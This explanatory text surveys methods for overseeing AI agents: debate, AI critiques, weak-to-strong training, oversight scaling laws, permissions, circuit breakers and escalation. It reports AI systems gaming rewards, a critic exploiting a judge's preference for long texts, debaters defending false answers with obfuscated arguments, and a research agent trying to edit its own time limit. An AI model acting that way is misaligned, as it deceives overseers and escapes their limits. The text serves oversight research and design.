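In the earlier policing example, an officer needed almost seven hours to read 40 witness statements and check whether an AI system's assessment had left anything out. Suppose the officer gives each statement to an AI assistant and asks whether it mentions a vehicle and, if so, where and when. The officer can read the 40 short answers in about ten minutes and see whether the same van appears twice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains this approach, called *factored cognition*, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

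*Iterated amplification* is a training method that Paul Christiano and co-authors proposed in 2018. A person answers hard questions with help from several copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers on its own. The new model helps the person answer still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and co-authors proposed in the same year, focuses on evaluation. Developers first use people's judgments to train models on tasks that people can judge easily, such as summarizing one statement. Those models then help people judge a harder task, such as assessing a whole case, and developers use those judgments to train the next model. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of learned evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgment.

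Small errors can add up in such a hierarchy. If each assistant reads its statement correctly 99 percent of the time, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 40 answers is wrong. Some questions also don't divide well, because two statements may contradict each other and an assistant that sees only one of them cannot report it.

A related method rewards a model for each correct step of its work, not just for the final result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where people or programs can check individual steps. When agents do open-ended work, there are often no right answers to check each step against. According to the survey, it is too early to rank the methods for agents in commercial use.

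### AI-written critiques

AI can also help more simply, by giving the reviewer a list of possible faults without splitting up the work. A specific criticism is often easy to check. If one possible fault is that the assessment misquotes statement 14, the officer can look up the statement and find out in a minute whether it does.

OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 that they helped people find faults in code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the critics in these studies sometimes invented problems. They also cite a 2022 finding that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticize. AI critiques can therefore keep up with AI work only if, as models grow, their critiques improve at least as much as their work becomes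 harder to criticize.

Scientific peer review has since provided a large practical test. The organizers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, supplemented human reviews with AI-written ones and surveyed participants about them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents valued the AI reviews for being thorough and for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Respondents also complained that the AI misread papers and got facts wrong.

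For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 specialist scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found a similar mixture. They made 392 comments that named a concrete strength or weakness of the AI reviews, and about two-thirds of these were about weaknesses. This doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse overall, since people may be more likely to comment on faults than on good work.

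Even an accurate critique can narrow a reviewer's attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests, based on a small feasibility study, that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which issues human supervisors notice. A reviewer who receives ten possible faults may check those ten and not look for others. Writing down one's own view first, as suggested earlier for anchoring, may help here too.

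### Debate before a judge

When there is only one critic, nobody answers its false objections. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two AI models. Both receive a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, so training should push both models toward honesty.

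A debate can be much shorter than the full argument because the models discuss only the point on which they disagree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how it works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The judge can test one number but has no time to test them all. The right answer is six, but a model called Alice answers seven. Her opponent, Bob, says that she is wrong. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half that he says is wrong. They continue until one number is left:

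| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice divides it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge confirms that each pair of numbers adds up and that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice couldn't avoid losing, because if her total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong too. If she had truthfully answered six, Bob could not have led the judge to a false claim. For the numbers up to a million, the debate would take 20 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

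Disputes about an agent's work could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another claims that a function in it gives a wrong result. The first model traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a single step that uses a library, a collection of ready-made code. In the end, the models disagree only about which version of the library is installed on the live system, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

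Irving and colleagues compare debate to results in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let *H* stand for a judge who can quickly and reliably check a short statement about a question *q*. If one model supplies an answer *x*, the judge checks *H*(*q*, *x*), which is enough for any question whose answer is easy to verify. If an opponent can reply with *y*, Alice wins only if her *x* survives every possible reply:

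∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take impossibly long. The result assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

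The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge, which had to recognize a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. When two debating programs chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows where Alice's mistake is. But a debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this in debates between people at OpenAI, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not answer briefly. Researchers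 call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob, the honest debater, can tell which. If Bob has to attack a particular step, then 99 times out of 100 he will pick a sound one, the judge will correctly find it sound, and he will lose to a bad argument.

An earlier solution, doubly efficient debate, required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a program, debaters would have to document why every part works, which loses much of the advantage of debating a single point.

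Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, which gives the two models different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

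Bob no longer has to find the flaw in the 100-step argument, because he can give every step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 37 percent, so the argument isn't convincing. To make it convincing, Alice has to show that Bob has rated a step too low. Suppose a challenge wins or loses her the difference between Bob's probability and the truth. If she challenges a step at random, her average gain is zero, because she gains one percentage point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the one time she picks the flawed step.

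However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If all 100 steps are true, Bob can still give each a probability of 99 percent, and Alice gains only one point by correcting him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success to an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that a program works is more stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because doubt about any one test matters little. When an honest prover has no stable argument, the method rejects a true claim.

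Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The proof is about idealized players, so it doesn't show how well real models would estimate probabilities or how often people would judge the final claim correctly.

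### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

*Weak-to-strong generalization* accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to train a model that does not copy them. Collin Burns and co-authors at OpenAI tested this in 2023 with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

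share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

Consider a supervisor that scores 60 percent on a task and a stronger model that scores 80 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90 percent when trained on correct ones. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the stronger model has recovered 20 of the 30 points between 60 and 90, or two-thirds. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the best method produced performance close to that of GPT-3.5. That method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers even when they differed from the labels. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

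A strong model can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Scattered mistakes in the labels matter little, but consistent ones may teach it the wrong task. Tired overseers who approve whatever reads well, as in the feedback loop described earlier, make consistent mistakes. Human mistakes may be more consistent than a small model's, so the experiment may overstate how well human supervision would work.

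### How researchers test these methods

To test whether a method helps, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between ordinary people's and experts'. Suppose office workers use an AI model to answer medical questions. Doctors answer the same questions, but their answers are hidden from the workers and used only for scoring. If the method works, the workers' answers should come close to the doctors'.

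Samuel Bowman and co-authors at Anthropic tested a simple version of this in 2022. People answered exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did better than both the assistant alone and people working without it.

Many debate experiments have artificially created a knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge by letting only the debaters read a text. Elasky and colleagues warn that some of the benefit in these experiments may come from debaters quoting useful passages, not from the judge getting better at checking arguments. An overseer who has all the files but lacks the time or skill to understand them might gain less from debate.

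Sandwiching also gets harder as models improve, because it requires experts who are better than the model at the task. Once no such experts exist, researchers need another way to establish the right answer, such as a proof checker in mathematics.

### Do debates help people judge?

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Consultancy is therefore close to how most people now use AI.

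*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the best-known early experiment, used human debaters who could read a story that the judges could not see. Judges answered questions about the story correctly 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which one consultant argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. Many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Experiments in 2024 with AI debaters also found that debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

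In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that are not widely known. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion.

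Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy. This is good evidence that a debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges in the debate group remained unreliable, since guessing would give 50 percent. They also started lower than the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, there were probably about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to be confident that the final accuracies really differ.

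Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted votes within small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. A company may therefore get better judgments by collecting independent answers than by holding a meeting.

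Judges who were more confident were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 percent of judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75 percent among people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had argued for asking judges for probabilities so that a confusing debate would leave them unsure instead of confidently wrong. Developers could train only on the confident judgments, though in this experiment that would have meant discarding almost three-quarters of all judgments.

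Reading the debates did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model could therefore remove the benefit.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

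Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. They used five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, debate significantly improved the judgments of three pairs and made no difference to the other two. The main effect in the three pairs that improved was a fall of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted.

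For a pair to succeed, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's points. In the two unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and after seeing the criticism the judge did much less checking of its own and mostly summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could easily measure both conditions before relying on an AI critic.

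A single critique provided most of the benefit and used fewer resources than a full debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This may not hold for long human arguments, where a reply can reveal that an objection was false, but it suggests trying one independent critique before building anything more elaborate.

### Training with a critic

Debate may be more useful during training than for any single verdict. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge rewards a model's answers, and the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge rates highly. This is called *reward hacking*. A simple example is a cleaning robot that hides the mess under a rug. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study at Google DeepMind.

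The researchers trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In the basic version, the judge read the solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of yes votes was the model's reward. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of no votes. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

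Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solutions did not get worse. The critic raised the best accuracy only modestly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers. The stability is more useful than the gain in accuracy, because developers who don't have the correct answers cannot see when a model has started to get worse and so don't know when to stop training.

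The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. A 150-word limit solved this, but a short critique may not have room for a subtle point. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict it. A critic trained against human judges could learn to exploit human biases instead.

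### Overseer and system as rated players

All of these methods depend on how far the overseer lags behind the system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between two players with ratings like those in chess. The overseer is called the Guard, and the system, which tries to defeat oversight, is called the Houdini. If their ratings in the game are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

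1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1 percent.

A model's skill in a particular game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each role increased with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill to be flat for models too weak to play, then rise steadily, then level off once further ability no longer helped.

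"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" reports how AI models performed in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden faults in code, and a simulated attempt to contain an AI system. In the main debate test, the judge acted as the overseer and the debaters as the systems being overseen. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were not noticeably harder to judge. In the code game, general ability helped the model that planted faults more than the model that looked for them.

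The researchers then calculated how likely oversight is to succeed through a chain of overseers, which they call *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target system. Every link has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for its links.

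Suppose a game favors the Guard, played by the overseer, by 600 points when both players have the same general ability, and skill in the game rises one point for each point of general ability. A target system 800 points more capable than the trusted overseer then has a 200-point advantage, and the overseer would win only 24 percent of the time. If the overseer instead supervises a model halfway between them, and that model supervises the target, each link favors the Guard by 200 points and succeeds 76 percent of the time. Both links succeed 58 percent of the time. Four links, each covering a 200-point gap in ability, raise this to about 68 percent. With more than four, the overall success rate falls because the risk of failure at the extra links outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

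A single step is usually better than a chain in games that favor the Houdini even when the players are equally capable, because smaller steps don't remove that advantage.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight when the target system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the skills they had measured and the best number of links. It was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for the code game and 9.4 percent for the containment game. These rates generally fall as the gap grows. Debate's rate is barely better than chance, and it is the highest partly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

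These estimates come from simple games and models that are now old. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to act as adversaries, tested only single steps, and assumed that the links in a chain succeed or fail independently. But an overseer that misses a problem in one model may pass the same blind spot to the next. The framework is more useful for showing when a chain could help than for predicting how often a real one would succeed.

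### Can models judge research proposals?

AI can do some safety research when a test can show whether the result is good, but no such test exists for deciding which research is worth doing. In a 2026 project, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to mitigate known failures in other models. It chose these problems partly because a benchmark can measure whether a fix works, without relying on a fallible person's judgment.

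*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models make that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

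The best model in August 2026, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human expert. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

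The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and the human figure is an estimate. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models did little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it and too little to whether the research was worth doing.

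A model that cannot pick the better of two research proposals might still work as a critic, since a critic only has to find a real flaw in one of them. But on this evidence, a developer who used a model's own preferences as the reward for research proposals would be training on something close to noise.

Human agreement scores rose from 53 percent before the researchers talked to each other to 68 percent afterwards. The second figure counts only strongly confident judgments, and some of the rise comes from leaving out the harder cases. But some disagreements had a simple cause, such as one researcher misreading the proposal, which a colleague could correct in a short conversation.

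## Can people set limits in advance and be asked only when it matters?

People can set useful limits in advance, especially against harm that they can name, measure during the run or undo afterwards. This lets them do much of the judging before the run, when nobody has to hurry. But no set of limits covers every case, so some decisions still come up while the agent is working. The agent then has to decide for itself or pass the decision to a person, which is called *escalation*. An agent that escalates everything brings back approval fatigue, so it has to ask rarely and at the right moments.

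### Permissions and isolated environments

The strongest way to limit an agent is to make an action impossible. In the storage example, the manager could give the agent its own account that can read everything but delete only log files. The cloud software then blocks any other deletion, whatever the agent's reasons and however fast it works. A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole workspace, which is why most of the actions in OpenAI's illustration needed no approval.

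Passi and Singh call this kind of preparation *steering* and divide it into two parts. *Configuration* sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent can open, how much computing time it may use and which actions need approval. *Guidance* helps the agent work well within those boundaries, for instance by revising its plan or breaking a large job into smaller ones. Configuration can rule out a particular failure, while guidance only makes it less likely, since the agent may misread the guidance.

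Steering is also hard for users, who have to anticipate the failures of a system they did not build. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to explain what each setting does and how it changes the agent's work. Without that explanation, a manager who opens a page of unfamiliar permissions will probably accept the defaults.

A limit is also much stronger if the agent cannot change it. Sakana AI's research system could edit the code that set its time limit, and tried to do so. A ban in the agent's instructions works only if the agent interprets and applies it correctly, so important bans should be enforced by software the agent cannot change, for example through the bank's payment limits or the cloud provider's access rules.

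Tight permissions can also block useful actions. An agent that cannot delete old backups, for example, leaves the company paying to store them. Somebody has to widen the permissions for a new job and remember to narrow them afterward, though permissions that expire when the job ends would remove the need to remember.

### Actions that people can undo or delay

Designers can also let the agent act but keep the result from becoming final. A deleted file can go to a holding area, an edit can leave the old version in place, and an email can wait ten minutes before it goes out. Wiener warned about machines that act both fast and irrevocably, and these designs make actions reversible without slowing the agent much.

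The right delay depends on how long people take to notice a mistake. Thirty days is too short for the order database because the accountant opens it once a year, but 13 months would cover the full year. If the database costs $20 a month to store, holding it for 13 months costs $260, probably much less than reconstructing a year of orders. For log files, a week may be enough. Some data should not stay in a holding area at all, such as data a customer has a legal right to have erased.

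Whether an action is reversible can change during a run. For example, deleting a database can't be undone if the agent has already deleted its backups. A list of permitted action types doesn't account for this. A better rule would have the cloud software block deletion of the last remaining copy of anything.

Actions that reach other people, such as sending a message, are usually the hardest to undo. But irreversible actions may be few. If the ten agents in the earlier example take about 58 of them an hour, a person who needs 30 seconds for each could check them all in about half an hour, provided that the software can identify which actions are irreversible.

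### Circuit breakers

When an action can't be forbidden or undone, limiting how often an agent can take it can keep the damage small. The number of harmful actions an agent can take before anyone responds is its rate multiplied by the response time. An agent that deletes one item every 5 seconds can delete 120 in the ten minutes it takes a manager to reach a screen. If the software allows only one deletion every ten minutes, the agent can delete one or two in that time and can still read and sort files at full speed.

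Stock exchanges have long experience with automatic limits of this kind. A *circuit breaker* halts trading when prices fall too far in a day. The US rules appear in the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, and the South Korean ones in Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026):

| | United States (S&P 500 index) | South Korea (KOSPI index) |
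|---|---|---|
| **First stage** | 7% fall: 15-minute halt | 8% fall: 20-minute halt |
| **Second stage** | 13% fall: 15-minute halt | 15% fall: 20-minute halt |
| **Third stage** | 20% fall: closed for the day | 20% fall: closed for the day |

Both countries measure the fall from the previous day's close. In the United States, the first two stages do not halt trading at or after 3:25 p.m. In South Korea, a ten-minute auction at a single price follows each of the shorter halts. The Korean exchange can also activate a "sidecar", which temporarily restricts program trading and leaves the rest of the market open.

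Separate American rules for single stocks set a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

These limits are in regular use. The KOSPI breaker halted trading on July 28, 2026 and again the next day. The second halt was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The American breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

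A halt stops everyone from buying and selling, including people who urgently need cash. It may also unsettle the market afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines the halts of March 2020 and finds that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But people also traded more and bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilize the market.

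*Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, examines the same halts and is more favorable. It finds that returns stabilized and trading costs fell after the halts. It also finds that traders who expected a halt tended to hold back rather than rush to sell (a "magnet effect"). The two studies seem to disagree about trading costs, perhaps because they measure them differently. Four halts in a single crisis are also limited evidence for any general conclusion.

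A market circuit breaker halts trading when a number crosses a preset limit, and people look for the cause during the halt. The same approach is useful for AI agents because nobody has to understand the problem before the system stops. At Knight Capital, the router kept trading while staff tried to find out what was wrong. Software that enforced the account's $2 million limit would have stopped it within seconds.

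An agent's circuit breaker could respond to the number of files deleted, the money spent or the messages sent in an hour. Unlike a stock market's circuit breaker, it would need to stop the agent at a point where no job is half done and keep it paused until somebody responds. A market can reopen after 15 minutes because thousands of people have used the time to think, but an agent that pauses at 3 a.m. may have nobody watching.

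### Human in command as a working design

For the storage job, putting people in command could mean a weekly routine:

1. Before the run, the manager asks each department what data it must keep. An administrator then sets the agent's permissions, the holding periods and the limit on deletions.
2. During the run, the agent works freely within those limits and asks about a few kinds of case that the manager has specified.
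3. Once a week, the manager reads the agent's questions, the actions that the software refused and the list of items waiting for permanent deletion, and then adjusts the limits.

The first step helps most because it includes the accountant. An approval prompt reaches only the person at the screen, who may not know who else uses the database.

The third step matters because limits go out of date. American exchanges used thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent for halting trading until February 2013, according to the SEC. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Trading continued because the fall did not quite reach 10 percent. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) describes a consensus that a halt would have been better, and the exchanges lowered the thresholds. After the halts of 2020, the SEC asked the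 exchanges to study how the new rules had worked. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) appeared a year after those halts. A company whose agents change every few months would have to review its limits much faster.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have proposed a similar division of labor, which they call *supervised delegation*. They place it between using AI as a tool, which does specific things through a fixed interface, and using it as a fully autonomous system, which pursues its own goals for as long as it runs. A delegate can plan and make decisions like an autonomous system, but only within a task someone gives it, and it has no lasting goals outside that task.

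The task includes what the person obviously meant as well as what they literally said. A delegate clearing log files would know to keep the log an auditor asked for yesterday. If it noticed an unused database, it would leave the database alone, even if deleting it would save money. Tallinn and Ngo accept that this rules out some useful initiative. They prefer a clear boundary because it is easier to train for and prevents a gradual slide into full autonomy before people understand the risks.

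In Tallinn and Ngo's proposal, users provide most of the supervision by judging the system's behavior after it is in use. Developers then train later versions on those judgments, and penalize actions outside the task even when the user liked the result. Users can often tell whether an agent went beyond its instructions, even if they cannot foresee all the consequences. But Tallinn and Ngo do not expect human judgments to be enough in the long run, partly because AI systems will make decisions and produce data faster than people can follow. They suggest adding AI-assisted supervision, including debate.

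### Meaningful human control

Control in advance raises the philosophical question of whether a person can control a system that acts while they are asleep. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address this by defining "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from the weapons debate, more precisely. They argue that a person who is present may still lack control, because they may push a button without the information or ability to make a real choice. They also argue that people can control a system from far away or long beforehand if it meets two conditions.

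The *tracking* condition requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". If the reasons or the facts were different, the system's behavior would change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

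The storage agent makes the same kind of mistake as an image classifier that labels a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture. The company wants to delete databases that nobody needs, but the agent looks for ones that nobody has opened in the last 90 days. Most files that go unopened that long are no longer needed, but the order database still is.

To test whether the agent responds to the company's reasons, the manager could add a note to the company's records that the accountant needs the database, then run the agent on a copy of the account. If the agent still selects the database for deletion, it is not responding to those reasons, whatever explanation it gives.

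The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who gives an agent unlimited deletion rights on Friday may be responsible for what it deletes on Sunday.

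Someone else may also have made the earlier decision. A pilot should check that the cockpit systems will allow a proper response in an emergency, but depends on engineers and inspectors to make that check possible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks feasible for users. They also say that their two conditions for meaningful human control are necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good, since people can have such control over a system and still use it for bad ends.

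### Control, or only someone to blame?

Tracking is a form of control in the sense used here because it concerns what the system does, whereas tracing mainly concerns who answers for the result. Even if a company named a responsible manager for every agent, an agent could still delete the company's database.

Supporters of the theory reject that kind of tracing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg and explains that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or an engineer as responsible would not satisfy the condition. The person needs suitable training, and the system has to make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the theory into four properties that engineers can design for:

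- The system has an explicit domain of operation that covers social norms and values as well as technical conditions, and it stays within that domain.
- The people and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who know that they are responsible.

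The third property is the best protection against a moral crumple zone. A manager who can approve or refuse an agent's requests but cannot change its permissions should not bear sole responsibility for a deletion that better permissions would have prevented.

Responsibility can also improve control indirectly. People who expect to answer for an agent's mistakes have a reason to set its limits carefully before it starts, though they need the time and authority to do so. Once the agent is running, only those limits and human intervention can change what happens.

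Kozlovski adds that both conditions are harder to meet when the relevant reasons do not favor any one action. Suppose a company can afford to store either its old orders or its old design drawings, and each is valuable in a different way. A system can take every reason into account and still have no basis for choosing. If it chooses anyway, the responsible person may be unable to explain why it kept one and not the other. Such choices are good candidates for escalation to a person, who can decide what matters to the company and stand by the decision.

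### When is it worth asking?

An agent should ask a person when the expected benefit is greater than the cost of the interruption:

chance the action is unwanted × loss if it is × chance the person catches it > cost of asking

Suppose a deletion has a 1 percent chance of being unwanted, an unwanted deletion would cost the company $10,000, and the manager, if asked, would catch the mistake 90 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.01 × $10,000 × 0.9, or $90. If an interruption costs $5 of the manager's time, the agent should ask. If the possible loss is only $100, asking is worth 90 cents, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

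The formula also shows why making actions reversible saves people's attention. If a 13-month hold reduces the loss from $10,000 to the $50 it costs to restore the database, asking is worth only 45 cents, so the agent no longer needs to ask, even though it is no more reliable than before.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends heavily on how often people catch mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent, and at that rate asking about the $10,000 deletion is worth $13.60. After 50 or more requests, they caught 5 percent, which makes asking worth exactly the $5 it costs.

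Asking too often can therefore reduce the total benefit of asking. Suppose a manager receives ten requests a day about possible losses of $10,000, each with the same 1 percent risk, and catches 90 percent of the mistakes. On average, the requests prevent $900 in losses a day and cost $50 in interruptions, for a net gain of $850. The company then adds 90 requests a day about possible losses of $1,000, also with a 1 percent risk. Each new request looks worthwhile by itself, since at a 90 percent catch rate it prevents an average of $9 in losses and costs $5. But if the manager catches only half of the mistakes when there are 100 requests a day, the original ten prevent an average of $500 in losses and the new ones $450. After subtracting $500 for the interruptions, the net gain is only $450.

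The downside of asking a question therefore includes any harm it does to the answers to other questions. Nobody knows how large this effect is for most kinds of work, and the results from Anthropic and Yan conflict, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own approvers.

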